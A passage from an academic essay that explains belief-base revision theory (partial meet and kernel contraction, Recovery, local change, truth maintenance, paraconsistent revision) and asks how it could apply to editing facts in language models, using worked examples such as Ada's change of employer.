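This is partial meet contraction. AGM uses the same construction, but applies it to the closed set K.

Hansson's *Coherentist Contraction* gives a reason for intersecting several remainders instead of keeping only the best one. Suppose I believe that Annie is Mary's daughter and that Beata is Mary's daughter, and then find grounds to doubt that Mary has two daughters. One remainder keeps the belief about Annie, and the other keeps the belief about Beata. If my reasons for the two beliefs were equally strong, choosing between them would be arbitrary, so I should give up both.

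If the base contains only the two sentences about Annie and Beata, this leaves me no longer believing that Mary has any daughter, although nothing I learned suggests that both beliefs were wrong. A closed belief set can retain "Annie or Beata is Mary's daughter", but a base can do so only if that disjunction is itself a member. Hansson also considers bases that contain the disjunction of any two of their members, which solves this problem but makes the bases closer to being deductively closed.

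Partial meet contraction has two limiting cases. In maxichoice contraction, the agent always selects exactly one remainder. In full meet contraction, she selects all of them. *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) notes that a given base has only one full meet contraction but usually several maxichoice contractions.

Both limits give bad results on belief sets. Suppose K contains ¬p and the agent revises it by p. Full meet contraction leads to the drastic rule that keeps only p and its consequences. Maxichoice contraction leaves her with too many beliefs. For every sentence q, any remainder of K by ¬p contains either p→q or p→¬q, so once she adds p, she believes either q or ¬q. For example, on learning that a friend has changed jobs, she would form a view on whether the number of stars is even.

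A base avoids both problems. Maxichoice contraction keeps as many of the stored sentences as it can and adds no new opinions, because the stray conditionals were never in the base. Full meet contraction removes every sentence that helps to imply p, which may be far too many, but it keeps the rest, including the location of the Louvre if that has nothing to do with p. A base therefore partly protects what editors call locality, even if the selection function is poor.

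Four postulates characterise partial meet contraction on a base:

- Success: if p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(A÷p). Unless p is a tautology, it no longer follows.
- Inclusion: A÷p ⊆ A. Contraction adds nothing.
- Relevance: if q ∈ A and q ∉ A÷p, then there is a set A′ such that A÷p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A, p ∉ Cn(A′) and p ∈ Cn(A′ ∪ {q}).
- Uniformity: if every subset of A that implies p also implies q, and vice versa, then A÷p = A÷q.

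Relevance prevents needless losses. When the agent gives up p, she may drop a sentence q only if some part of the old base that includes everything she kept does not imply p but would if she added q. Uniformity applies to sentences that are implied by exactly the same subsets of the base, even if they mean different things. The agent must end up with the same base whichever of them she gives up. In the base {p∧q}, for example, giving up p must have the same result as giving up q.

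Hansson proved that an operation on a base satisfies all four postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. So we can check a proposed contraction method against the postulates without knowing how it selects what to keep.

### Why a restored belief need not bring others back

On closed belief sets, AGM contraction also satisfies a postulate called Recovery:

K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

If the agent withdraws p and then adds it again, she gets back everything she believed before. Sometimes this is right. For example, a man who can't find his house key in the usual pocket, and finds it half a second later, again believes everything he believed before.

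Recovery gives the wrong result in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Levi. An agent believes that a coin was tossed (t) and that it landed heads (h). To consider whether it would have landed heads if tossed, she withdraws t and then adds it back. Withdrawing t forces her to withdraw h too, because a coin that landed heads must have been tossed. But under Recovery, h returns with t, so she concludes that a toss would have come up heads.

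The conditional t→h causes the problem. It is in K because h is, and it survives the contraction because it can never help to prove t. If a set X together with t→h implies t, then X alone implies t. Every remainder is as large as possible, so it contains the conditional. When the agent adds t again, h follows from t and t→h.

Now suppose she has a base consisting of t, h and some unrelated background beliefs. The only remainder contains just the background beliefs. When she adds t to it, h does not follow, because t→h was only derived from h and disappeared with it. Recovery fails, and she has no opinion on how the coin would land, which is what we want.

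Recovery can also bring back a belief that the new information doesn't support. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, an agent believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. She gives up the belief that he is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later she learns that he is a shoplifter, so she believes again that he is a criminal. By Recovery, she must also believe again that he is a mass murderer.

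The same mechanism would undermine attempts to make a model forget private information. Suppose a closed belief set contains "Ada had hepatitis", and we contract it by "Ada has been ill". If the contraction satisfies Recovery, the result still contains "if Ada has been ill, she had hepatitis". Anyone who then tells the model that Ada has been ill will restore the diagnosis. If a belief base contains the diagnosis but no such conditional, contraction removes the diagnosis, and adding "Ada has been ill" afterward does not restore it.

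Makinson defended Recovery by arguing that the counterexamples rely on the idea that we believe one thing only because of another, which a bare belief set does not represent. Fermé and Hansson recount Hansson's reply that actual human beliefs always have such a structure, so we have no reliable intuitions about sets that lack it. The two positions are closer than they look, because Makinson's point also explains why a closed set gives the wrong result for the coin. A base supplies at least some of the missing structure by distinguishing basic beliefs from derived ones.

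Fermé and Hansson note that Relevance and Recovery are equivalent on closed sets, given the other basic AGM postulates. So Relevance, the principle that an agent should not drop sentences needlessly, is harmless on a base but leads to Recovery on a closed set, where conditionals such as t→h are among the sentences to protect. Almeida and Casals report that no weaker replacement for Recovery has yet gained wide acceptance.

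### Kernels and incisions

One can also approach contraction from the other end and ask what makes p follow in the first place. A p-kernel is a smallest subset of the base that implies p, in effect one complete argument for p with no idle premises. Fermé, Saez and Sanz (2003), in *Multiple Kernel Contraction*, restate the definition that Hansson gave in 1994. X is a p-kernel of A if and only if:

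- X ⊆ A;
- p ∈ Cn(X);
- if Y ⊂ X, then p ∉ Cn(Y).

To stop p from following, the agent has to break every one of these arguments. An incision function σ decides where to cut. It may select only sentences that occur in some kernel, and it must select at least one from each non-empty kernel. (The only empty kernel is that of a tautology, which no cut can remove.) If A⫫p stands for the set of all p-kernels, kernel contraction is simply what remains after the cuts:

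A÷p = A \ σ(A⫫p)

On bases, every partial meet contraction is also a kernel contraction, but the reverse does not hold. Kernel contraction satisfies Success, Inclusion and Uniformity, and replaces Relevance by a weaker condition:

- Core-retainment: if q ∈ A and q ∉ A÷p, then there is a set A′ ⊆ A such that p ∉ Cn(A′) and p ∈ Cn(A′ ∪ {q}).

Under core-retainment, A′ no longer has to include what the agent keeps. This condition requires only that q contributed to some argument for p, while relevance also requires that q could still contribute to one given everything that remains.

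Fermé and colleagues extend the method to several sentences at once. Suppose we want a model to forget both Ada's address and her telephone number. Contracting by the conjunction of the two isn't enough, because the model could forget one and keep the other. In what they call package contraction, the kernels are the smallest subsets that imply at least one of the unwanted sentences. Removing at least one sentence from each kernel removes both the address and the number.

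Kernels also provide a way to repair a contradictory base. To consolidate a base is to contract it by ⊥, a sentence that stands for a contradiction:

A! = A÷⊥

To consolidate an inconsistent base, the agent removes something from each of its smallest inconsistent subsets, called kernels. This is possible because contradictory bases can differ. Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues (2017) compare {p, ¬p, q} with {p, ¬p, ¬q} in *Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence*. Both imply every sentence in the language, but contracting by p leaves {¬p, q} from the first and {¬p, ¬q} from the second. A closed belief set can't be usefully consolidated, because any contradiction turns it into the same set of all sentences.

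An agent who contracts an inconsistent belief base by any sentence also has to consolidate it. An inconsistent set implies every sentence, so the agent has to repair all the contradictions in the base, including those unrelated to the sentence being given up.

### Two orders of revision

Expanding a base A by a sentence p adds only p, so A+p = A ∪ {p}. The agent can contract the base before or after expanding it.

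- Internal revision: A∗p = (A÷¬p) ∪ {p}. The agent first withdraws ¬p, then adds p.
- External revision: A∗p = (A ∪ {p})÷¬p. The agent first adds p, then withdraws ¬p.

Internal revision follows the Levi identity: the agent first removes not-p, then adds p. Between the two steps, she has no view on p. External revision reverses the order, so if p conflicts with her old sentences, her base is briefly contradictory. External revision, like consolidation, does not work on closed sets, because a contradictory closed set contains every sentence and no longer shows which ones she held before. A base keeps the old sentences alongside the new one. Hansson, in *Reversing the Levi identity* (1993), argues that external revision is an intuitively plausible way of changing one's mind. It resembles a system writing a new fact into a memory and only afterwards looking for entries that conflict with it.

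The order has a limited effect, since the kernels for ¬p are the same before and after the agent adds p. p itself can't belong to any of them, because if a set that contains p implies ¬p, then its other members already imply "if p, then ¬p", which is equivalent to ¬p. The choice among the old sentences can still differ, because in external revision the agent makes it when p is already in the base.

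Suppose an agent believes that Anna was at the party and that everyone at the party saw Ben. She then learns that Anna did not see Ben, and has to give up one belief or the other. Suppose instead that she learns a longer sentence, that Anna did not see Ben, who spent the evening in the cellar. This sentence contradicts the same subsets of her base as the shorter one, so under internal revision a version of Uniformity requires her to give up the same belief in both cases. Under external revision, she may use the information about the cellar and give up the belief that everyone saw Ben, even if she kept it in the first case. Fermé and Hansson list a different postulate that holds only for external revision, (A ∪ {p})∗p = A∗p, which means that revising by p gives the same result whether or not p was already in the base.

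An agent can also add p and then consolidate, which Hansson calls semi-revision. Consolidation may remove p itself, so Success can fail.

### One edit in full

Take a base of six sentences about a woman called Ada and two companies, Orion and Vega:

- p: Ada's employer is Orion.
- r: Orion is in Oslo.
- v: Vega is in Lima.
- w: People work in their employer's city.
- c: Everyone has only one employer.
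- u: Everyone works in only one city.

From p, r and w it follows that Ada works in Oslo. This is a merely derived belief, since the base does not contain it. The edit is p′, "Ada's employer is Vega". To make room for it, the agent has to contract by ¬p′, and there are two kernels:

- {p, c}: Ada works for Orion and has only one employer, so she does not work for Vega.
- {p, r, v, w, u}: her job at Orion puts her in Oslo, a job at Vega would put her in Lima, and she works in only one city.

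Since p is in both kernels, the agent can break both arguments by removing only p. The agent then adds p′, and the base becomes {p′, r, v, w, c, u}. Together, p′, v and w imply that Ada works in Lima. The belief that she works in Oslo is gone, although the agent did not edit it directly.

The agent could also keep p, but then she has to cut both c and one of r, v, w and u. If she cuts c and u, for instance, Ada has two employers and works in two cities, which is logically possible. An agent who used full meet contraction would give up all six sentences, because each is in at least one kernel, but would keep any unrelated sentences in the base.

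To get the intended result, we need to say which sentences are easier to give up. Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* does this for faulty circuits. The base contains a description of how each component behaves if it works, and the assumptions that the components work. When the output is wrong, we should remove as few assumptions as necessary and keep the description and the observation. In her example, an observation conflicts with the assumption that components Y and Z both work, so the diagnosis is that one of them is broken.

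The same policy works for Ada if we protect the general rules w, c and u and let the agent remove only particular facts. The only particular fact in {p, c} is p, so the agent must remove it, and removing it is enough.

Ada's base also shows what Relevance adds to Core-retainment. If the agent removes both p and c, the result is a legitimate kernel contraction, since c was part of an argument for ¬p′. But Relevance forbids the loss of c, because c does no harm once p is gone, and if the agent put p back, the kernel {p, r, v, w, u} would imply ¬p′ without c. Relevance is the better standard here, since an editing method that changed Ada's employer and also removed the belief that people have only one employer would satisfy the postulates for kernel contraction but violate those for partial meet contraction.

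Now add one more sentence to the original six:

- q: Ada works in Oslo.

Nothing changes in what the agent believes, since q followed anyway. But q is now a basic belief, and it gives rise to a third kernel for ¬p′:

- {q, v, w, u}: Ada works in Oslo, a job at Vega would put her in Lima, and she works in only one city.

Cutting p does not break this argument, so the agent needs a second cut. If the agent cuts q, the base places Ada in Lima, as before. But even if we protect the general rules, the agent can instead cut v, the belief that Vega is in Lima. The revised base is then {p′, q, r, w, c, u}. It still places Ada in Oslo, and it now implies that Vega is not in Lima, because Ada would work in Lima if Vega were there. The policy for Ada's base does not require the agent to prefer a true belief about Vega to an outdated one about Ada.

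If v was missing from the start, the error is harder to notice. An agent who has never heard where Vega is has only one kernel, {p, c}. She removes p, adds p′, and ends up with a base according to which Ada works for Vega in Oslo. The base is consistent, so no contradiction leads her to question q. Relevance and even Core-retainment forbid her to remove q, since it played no part in any argument for ¬p′. The revision is therefore flawless by the theory's standards, even though q is a stale belief.

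The problem can also appear later. Suppose the agent now learns v, that Vega is in Lima. This conflicts with her existing beliefs, because {p′, q, w, u} is a kernel for ¬v. It is the only one, and if she removes p′ from it, she undoes the original edit. An evaluator who tested the model right after that edit would have found the new employer in place and no inconsistency.

*In defense of base contraction* (Hansson 1992) names the ability to account for repeated changes as the most important advantage of belief bases. Ada's case shows that the contents of the base matter so much when changes repeat because a belief left over from one revision becomes a premise in the next.

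A consequence that is stored separately, as the old answer about gelato's capital may have been, has to be edited separately. Conversely, deleting q isn't enough to make the agent stop believing that Ada works in Oslo, because p, r and w still imply it. The agent has to give up at least one member of each kernel, {q} and {p, r, w}.

Before making a change, an editor could look for such duplicates by checking which members of the base follow from the others. Oveisi and colleagues define when one sentence depends on another relative to a base, and find that a weak form of dependence arises only if the base is redundant. This finding could help separate redundant sentences from informative ones.

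But a redundant sentence can also have independent support. Perhaps Ada once said that she works from her flat in Oslo and always will, whoever employs her. Then the editor should keep q and give up w, the rule that people work in their employer's city. The base contains the same seven sentences whether q was inferred or came from Ada, so the editor has to know where q came from.

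## Which theories also give up perfect reasoning?

A belief base need not be closed under consequence, but Hansson's postulates still use the consequence operation Cn, so the agent who holds the base reasons perfectly. Given the two facts about Russ and Hay, she already believes that Russ's wife was born in Showing. The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned could work this out only by writing out their reasoning.

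AGM assumes that an agent's beliefs form a deductively closed set and that the agent reasons perfectly. A theory can drop either assumption without the other. Hansson drops only the closed set, while other theories keep a closed set but close it under a weaker logic. A model of what a language model knows probably has to drop both assumptions.

### Inference as the model performs it

In *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics*, Wassermann (2010) writes Inf for any function from sets of sentences to sets of sentences, and reserves Cn for classical consequence. For a language model, Inf(A) can be defined as the set of conclusions the model actually draws from the premises A under a stated prompt and amount of computation. A different prompt or more computation gives a different operator. Since a model's answers vary, a sentence counts as a conclusion only if the model asserts it stably. Inf(A) need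 not be a subset of Cn(A), because models also draw conclusions that don't follow from their premises.

Cn has to satisfy Inclusion, Iteration and Monotony. Inclusion, A ⊆ Inf(A), is the easiest for a language model to satisfy, but it fails if the model overlooks a premise in a long text or rejects it.

Iteration requires that the model conclude nothing new when it takes its own conclusions as premises. Suppose the premises A are p, p→q and q→r, and the model can take only one step before answering. It concludes q but not r. With q as a premise, it would also conclude r, so r is in Inf(Inf(A)) but not in Inf(A). Written reasoning works similarly, since the model writes an intermediate conclusion and then reads it. An Inf that allows long written reasoning should therefore come closer to satisfying Iteration than one that requires an immediate answer.

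Monotony requires that adding premises never cancels a conclusion. *Physics of Language Models* gives a reason to doubt that language models satisfy it. On questions whose premises were all in the prompt, 500 tokens of other text removed most of the best models' advantage over guessing. The doubt remains even if the extra text counts as part of the prompt, which Inf holds fixed, and not as premises, because a larger base is also a longer text.

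### Which results survive

The original AGM results assume these three conditions and three more. First, Inf must include classical logic, a condition no language model meets. Second, Inf must be compact, which means that whatever follows from a set of sentences follows from some finite subset of it. Third, whatever follows both from X with p and from X with q must follow from X with p∨q.

Belief bases require much less of the inference operator Inf. Hansson and Wassermann proved in 2002 that the four postulates for partial meet contraction on a base (Success, Inclusion, Relevance and Uniformity) still characterise it when Inf replaces Cn, provided that Inf is monotonic and compact. Any operator is compact on a finite base, because the base is itself a finite subset. The theorem does not require iteration, so it can still apply to a model that stops reasoning too early.

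Iteration is harder to give up for belief sets than for bases. Wassermann reports that partial meet contraction carries over to sets closed under any operator that satisfies Inclusion, Iteration and Monotony, if Relevance replaces Recovery. Without Iteration, the set of everything the agent concludes from A, Inf(A), may not be closed under Inf, so it may not be a belief set. This is a good reason to combine a weak reasoner with a base.

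When Monotony fails, contracting by p can leave a base from which the model still concludes p. Suppose the base is {a, b, c}, and the model concludes p from a alone, loses that conclusion when either b or c alone is added, and recovers it when it has all three. Suppose also that b and c together don't yield p. The remainders, the largest subsets from which the model does not conclude p, are then {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. An agent who selects the first two keeps only their common element, a, from which the model concludes p, so the contraction fails even though none of the remainders yields p.

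One can repair this by definition. Let

Inf⁺(A) = ⋃{Inf(X) : X ⊆ A}

so that Inf⁺(A) contains whatever the model would conclude from some selection of the premises. Inf⁺ is monotonic, because every selection from a base is also a selection from any larger base. In the example, every set that contains a now implies p, the only remainder is {b, c}, and contraction works. The price is high, however. Twenty sentences allow more than a million selections, and Inf⁺ credits the model with conclusions that it reaches only when somebody shows it the right premises and nothing else.

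Revision also requires non-contravention: if ¬p ∈ Inf(A ∪ {p}), then ¬p ∈ Inf(A). In other words, adding a sentence must not make its negation newly derivable. Classical inference always satisfies this condition, but weaker inference may not. Suppose an agent uses a conditional only when she already has its antecedent, and her base consists of "if p, then q" and "if q, then not p". She can't yet derive ¬p, so she withdraws nothing before revising by p. Once she adds p, she derives q and then ¬p.

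Pardo, Dellunde and Godo, in *Base Belief Change for Finitary Monotonic Logics*, remove the condition by having the agent look for the largest subsets of the base that are consistent with p, rather than the largest that don't imply ¬p. In the example, she would keep one of the two rules. Their theorem holds for consistent inputs in every compact and monotonic logic. Their definition of a logic also includes a form of Iteration, but the proof doesn't use it. To apply the result to a language model, one would need to know when the model detects a contradiction, since "consistent" now means that Inf derives no contradiction.

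Wassermann points out that all the postulates change their meaning in the same way. After a successful contraction by p, the remaining base does not imply p according to Inf, but it may still do so classically. Suppose a model stores that Ada attends Dr Lund's clinic and that the clinic treats only hepatitis. If Inf includes only conclusions the model reaches immediately, and the model doesn't connect the two facts that quickly, contraction by "Ada has hepatitis" satisfies Success while leaving both facts in place, and a user who lets the model reason at length can still get the diagnosis.

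### Explicit and implicit belief

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed that logical omniscience is a property of implicit belief, and that explicit belief, what an agent actually believes, needs a separate logic. In that logic, an agent can explicitly believe p and "if p, then q" without explicitly believing q.

Marco Schaerf and Marco Cadoli later made the idea adjustable, with logics that are weaker than classical logic and easier to compute with. The agent chooses a set S of atomic sentences to attend to. An atomic sentence outside S and its negation may both count as true, so the agent can infer q from p and "not p, or q" only if p is in S. According to Wassermann, an empty S gives Levesque's logic of explicit belief, and an S with every relevant atomic sentence gives classical logic. The method's running time grows exponentially only with the size of S.

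Other logicians have replaced the single explicit level with an infinite series of levels, where a sentence belongs to level k if it can be concluded with effort of at most k. This suits language models better than a two-level division, because one model may manage two steps of inference without writing them out, and another may manage five.

Lorini and Schwarzentruber, in *Multi-Agent Belief Base Revision*, distinguish explicit from implicit belief more simply. An agent explicitly believes only the members of her base, so she may explicitly believe p∧q without explicitly believing p. She implicitly believes whatever is true in every state compatible with her base. The base has a core, which never changes, and a mutable part. If a new sentence contradicts the core, the agent rejects it. Otherwise she finds all the largest sets of mutable beliefs that include the new sentence and are consistent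 with the core, and keeps the beliefs common to all of them.

In the example of Ada, who moves from Orion in Oslo to Vega in Lima, suppose the core contains the general rules about employers and places of work, and the agent also stores "Ada works in Oslo". After the agent gives up the belief that Ada works at Orion, there are two largest sets, one with "Ada works in Oslo" and one with "Vega is in Lima". Their common part contains neither sentence, so the agent avoids the stale belief about Ada but loses a true belief about Vega.

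The scheme has no category for the conclusions that language models draw some of the time, because explicit belief involves no inference and implicit belief involves all of it. Inf belongs somewhere between the two.

### Revising only the relevant part

In *Local Change*, Wassermann and Hansson (1999) observe that an agent may have many beliefs but uses few of them at a time. They therefore define a consequence operator that applies only to the part of the base relevant to the sentence in question, and use it for contraction and revision.

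The relevant part, or compartment, around p consists of the kernels for p and for ¬p, excluding any that are inconsistent. Take the base {p, ¬p, q}. Classically it implies everything, so an agent who contracts it by q must also repair the contradiction about p. The compartment around q is {q}, because the only other kernel for q is the inconsistent {p, ¬p}. If she contracts only within this compartment, she can give up q without resolving the contradiction about p.

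Finding compartments this way is at least as hard as the revision itself, so Wassermann also describes a method that needs less computation. Two sentences are related if they share a variable, and the distance between any two sentences is the length of the shortest chain of related sentences in the base that connects them. The agent reasons classically, but only with sentences within a chosen distance of the input.

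For example, the larger circuit in Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* has eleven components. For each one, the base contains two sentences about how it behaves if it works and a third assuming that it does work, for a total of 33. Component y is an inverter, so its output E is on when its input C is off. Component z switches F on if D or E is on. Someone observes that C and F are both off.

1. At distance 1 are the sentences that mention C or F. These are the eight descriptions of y, z and two neighbouring components, w3 and w8. They don't conflict with the observation, because none of them implies that any component works.
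2. At distance 2 are the sentences that share a variable with those eight: the assumptions that the four components work, and the descriptions of two more components. The agent now has 16 sentences and a contradiction. If C is off and y works, E is on. If E is on and z works, F is on, but F is off.
3. The kernel contains the observation, one description each of y and z, and the assumptions that y and z work. The agent protects the descriptions and the observation, and gives up one of the two assumptions.

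She never looks at the other 17 sentences. If she had stopped at distance 1, she would have accepted the observation and kept assuming that every component worked. For any fixed distance, the method yields only valid conclusions but may miss some. It approaches classical logic as the distance grows.

Wassermann's own algorithm for circuits uses a directed relation. It starts at C and F, follows the dependencies through the circuit, and stops when it runs out of paths, time or memory. It retrieves only y, z and w8, which account for nine of the 33 sentences. Component w8 is irrelevant, but including it does no harm.

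Local change is part of a wider project to describe agents with finite memory and limited time, for whom every calculation uses resources (Wassermann 2000, *Resource Bounded Belief Revision*). An earlier report with the same title (1998) sorts beliefs by whether the agent represents them explicitly, whether they are currently active, and whether she accepts them fully or only provisionally. Some operations change a belief's status without adding or removing any beliefs. One might compare an inactive belief to a fact in a language model's weights that the current prompt does not activate. The two-hop failures would then be failures to activate the second fact, which is at least compatible with Shi's finding that models could complete the second hop once they had the right entity.

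### Simple rules and recorded reasons

Giving the agent a very weak logic can also make revision computationally feasible. In *Resource-bounded belief revision and contraction*, Alechina, Jago and Logan describe an agent whose memory contains only atomic sentences and their negations. The agent also has fixed rules of the form "if A₁, …, Aₙ, then B", and its only form of inference is to add B when its memory contains all of A₁, …, Aₙ. It does not conclude B from the two rules "if A, then B" and "if not A, then B".

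For every belief, the agent records its justifications, each of which lists the premises of a rule that she applied. An observation has a justification with no premises. To contract by A, she does the following:

1. Delete every justification in which A is a premise.
2. For each justification of A, contract by its weakest premise, using the same procedure.
3. Delete A.

A justification is as strong as its weakest premise, and a belief is as strong as its strongest justification. With r rules of at most k premises each and n beliefs in memory, contraction takes time proportional to kr + n. This form of contraction still satisfies all the basic AGM postulates for contraction except Recovery. For example, if the agent believes A, and believes B only because of the rule "if A, then B", contracting by B removes both beliefs, and adding B again does not restore A.

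To revise, the agent adds the new sentence, applies its rules until they yield nothing new, and removes the weaker member of each contradictory pair. This operation violates Success, because the new sentence may itself be removed if it is the weakest support for another removed sentence. Alechina and colleagues doubt that an autonomous agent should satisfy Success.

This agent is logically omniscient only with respect to her own weak logic. If she stops before applying all her rules, Alechina and colleagues count only the rules she has applied as beliefs, so her beliefs are again closed. This is less convincing for a language model, which can state both of the facts that it fails to combine. The weak logic also lets contradictions go undetected. An agent with the rules "if A, then B" and "if not A, then B" can believe "not B" indefinitely without noticing a problem.

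The records of justifications come from truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle developed in 1979, before AGM, so that programs could keep track of why they held each belief. When such a system gives up a belief, it traces the justifications back to their foundations and withdraws enough of those foundations to leave the belief unsupported. It also drops any other belief that has no justification left. AGM permits an agent to keep such a belief as long as it is consistent with the rest.

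Suppose an agent derived "Ada works in Oslo" from the beliefs that she works at Orion and that Orion is in Oslo, then gives up the belief that she works at Orion. The contraction procedure above deletes the justification but leaves the conclusion in memory. Alechina and colleagues give a second version, in the style of truth maintenance, that also deletes the conclusion without increasing the order of complexity. If Ada also told the agent that she always works from her flat in Oslo, the conclusion has a second justification and stays. A belief base makes the same distinction by including beliefs that Ada reported and leaving out those that were merely derived. But if somebody has stored a derived belief in the base, the base does not record where it came from.

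Doyle argued in 1992 that a practical theory has to give up logical closure and also AGM's demands about consistency and dependency. The rule-based agent suggests that he conceded too much, because reason maintenance and most of the AGM postulates are compatible if the logic is weak enough. Neither approach supplies the record of which beliefs depend on which. A program that applies explicit rules can easily keep such a record, and some systems for language model agents now do so too, but there is no comparable record for a fact that a model learned in training.

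### Living with contradictions

In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply every sentence. As Wassermann recounts, Greg Restall and John Slaney (1995) closed belief sets under a logic in which a sentence may be true, false, both or neither. A conclusion follows if it is at least true (true or both) whenever all the premises are. Suppose p is both true and false, and q is only false. Then p and ¬p are each at least true but q is not, so q does not follow from them.

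This removes two of the difficulties with Closure. A model that asserts both p and ¬p no longer counts as believing everything, and its belief set need not contain any tautologies, since a sentence may be neither true nor false. But "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" still follows from "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*". The agent is still a perfect reasoner, though in a weaker logic, and the theory doesn't account for the limited time she has to reason.

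The logic also no longer allows an inference that people often use. From "Ada works in Oslo or Lima" and "Ada does not work in Oslo", it doesn't follow that she works in Lima, because "Ada works in Oslo" might be both true and false. An editor who wants a model to draw such conclusions has reason to prefer local change, which keeps classical reasoning inside each compartment.

Restall and Slaney gave up Recovery and kept the AGM postulates for revision. But their version of partial meet contraction does not require remainders to be as large as possible, so it does not ensure that losses are small. Edwin Mares (2002) represented an agent by two sets, one of sentences she accepts and one of sentences she rejects, and required only that they not overlap. This representation is attractive for language models because one can test their assent and dissent separately.

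Graham Priest (2001) departed furthest from AGM. He proposed scoring whole sets of beliefs on several criteria and combining the weighted scores. His model violates every AGM postulate for revision, and he argued that it should, because he wanted to account for conceptual breakthroughs. It is unclear how the model would apply to ordinary factual changes, such as one prime minister replacing another.

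### When equivalent sentences have different effects

Extensionality requires that logically equivalent inputs have the same effect. Bozdag (2022), in *A Semantics for Hyperintensional Belief Revision Based on Information Bases*, illustrates the problem with "all husbands are married" and "every integer is the sum of four squares". Both are necessarily true, so a theory that treats them as equivalent implies that someone who learns the meaning of "husband" also learns a theorem about numbers. A hyperintensional theory distinguishes between such sentences. Bozdag reports that Francesco Berto and Aybüke Özgün do so by subject matter, since one sentence is about marriage and the other about integers, and that they keep classical logic.

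Bozdag's own theory uses a weaker logic and derives beliefs from an underlying layer of information. The agent has collections of information, which may be incomplete or contradictory, and an order of preference among them determines what she believes. New information changes her beliefs by changing the collections and the preferences. The beliefs need not be closed under classical consequence, but the theory assumes they are always consistent, which may not hold for a language model.

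A theory without Extensionality justifies less of a language model's sensitivity to wording than it seems to. "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" are about the same people and the same marriage, so a difference in subject matter can't justify a model's learning one and not the other. An evaluator needs an account of content on which the two sentences differ before she treats this uneven learning as a legitimate feature of the model's beliefs.

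### What one would have to measure

Applying any of the frameworks except the first to a language model also requires a decision about the prompt and the amount of computation.

| Framework | What the agent stores | What she infers | What happens to contradictions | What one would measure in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief base with Cn | Sentences held in their own right | Every classical consequence | She removes a member of each inconsistent kernel | Which facts the model holds independently of others |
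| Explicit and implicit belief | A base with a core and a mutable part | Nothing for explicit belief, everything for implicit belief | She rejects inputs that contradict the core, and otherwise gives up mutable beliefs | Which facts it states without inference, and which it never gives up |
| Local change | A base and a relation of relevance | Consequences of the relevant part | She repairs the relevant part and leaves the rest | Which stored facts affect its answer to a given question |
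| Resource-bounded revision | Beliefs with a status, such as active or provisional | What her time and memory allow | They must not make her believe everything | How its conclusions change with computation, and which facts a prompt activates |
| Rule-based agents | Atomic sentences, their negations and fixed rules | Whatever the rules yield | She removes the weaker of the two sentences | Which rules it applies reliably, and which facts prevail in a conflict |
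| Truth maintenance | Beliefs with their justifications | Conclusions with a recorded derivation | She traces them to their foundations and withdraws some | Which facts each answer came from, and whether it has other support |
| Paraconsistent revision | A set closed under a weaker logic | All consequences in that logic | They may remain without implying everything | Whether it asserts both p and ¬p, and whether this affects other answers |
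| Hyperintensional revision | Contents that logic alone does not distinguish | Consequences that depend on content as well as truth | In Bozdag's version, information may conflict but beliefs may not | Whether equivalent edits have different effects, and whether subject matter explains them |

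## What in a language model would be the belief base?

Hansson's theory begins with a finite set of sentences that somebody has already written down. A language model comes with no such list, so to treat an edit as the revision of a belief base, we first have to decide what the base is. The four plausible candidates are the sentences the model read in training, the facts it recalls without reasoning, the associations that researchers have located in its weights, and the entries in its prompt or in an external memory. To judge edits by a base, we need to be able to count its members and tell the model's basic beliefs from its derived ones.

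### Four candidates

The sentences in training text are easy to count, but they mix premises with conclusions. One article reports that Ada has joined Orion and another that she works in Oslo, with nothing in either to show that one fact explains the other. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their own text from Wikidata, a public database, so that some properties depended on others by design. A model can only memorise where a person studied, but someone who studied at a school of architecture is likely to be an architect, and a place of birth makes a certain citizenship likely. They trained a model on this text, edited it, and compared its probabilities for related facts with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The probabilities consistently differed, so the researchers could not predict how the edited model would behave from knowing which facts in the text were basic.

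Training text is also a record of where a model's beliefs came from, which is different from what it believes now. After training, editing either the corpus or the model leaves the other unchanged.

Immediate answers describe the model's present state better, but their number depends on what the evaluator chooses to ask. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021) makes this dependence explicit by starting from a fixed list of sentences. In that paper, a belief is a sentence labeled true or false, with a weight between 0 and 1 for its strength.

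Greenblatt's tests showed that the best models can often reason silently, so an immediate answer is not a reliable sign of a basic belief. If we count every immediate answer as basic, a model that gets better at silent reasoning will seem to have gained basic beliefs, even if it has stored nothing new. The method also counts some facts twice. The small models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained seem to have stored a fact and its reverse separately, so "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" would be two members of the base.

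A belief base is also hard to identify in the weights. In the lookup table that Meng and colleagues describe, each subject has its own vector. If each vector counted as one item, an item could cover many triples, since the vector for the Space Needle may carry its location, height and architect. Finding an association also doesn't explain why the model has it. If training text stated that Ada works in Oslo, the model may have stored that sentence in the same way as the facts from which it follows.

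We can read the entries in a prompt or an external memory directly. Their number depends on how the writer divided up the content, since the same information can be stored as two entries, {p, q}, or as one, {p∧q}. A derived belief also looks like a basic one unless somebody recorded where it came from. But an evaluator who writes the prompt herself knows exactly what is in it and what follows from what.

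### Changing one fact to see whether another moves

The example of Abe and Bob, who agreed about everything until they learned that the Liberal Party would oppose the subsidy, suggests a test that does not require reading the weights. An experimenter can ask the model about q, change its belief about p, and ask about q again. If the answer changes, the model had derived q from p. If the answer stays the same, the model held q in its own right.

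Whether q changes after an edit to p is uncertain evidence of whether q depended on p. After ordinary fine-tuning, Shi's models could state a new fact but could not use it in the second hop, so q may stay the same even though it depended on p. It may also stay the same because the model has another reason to believe it. And q may change by accident if the edit disturbed facts unrelated to p.

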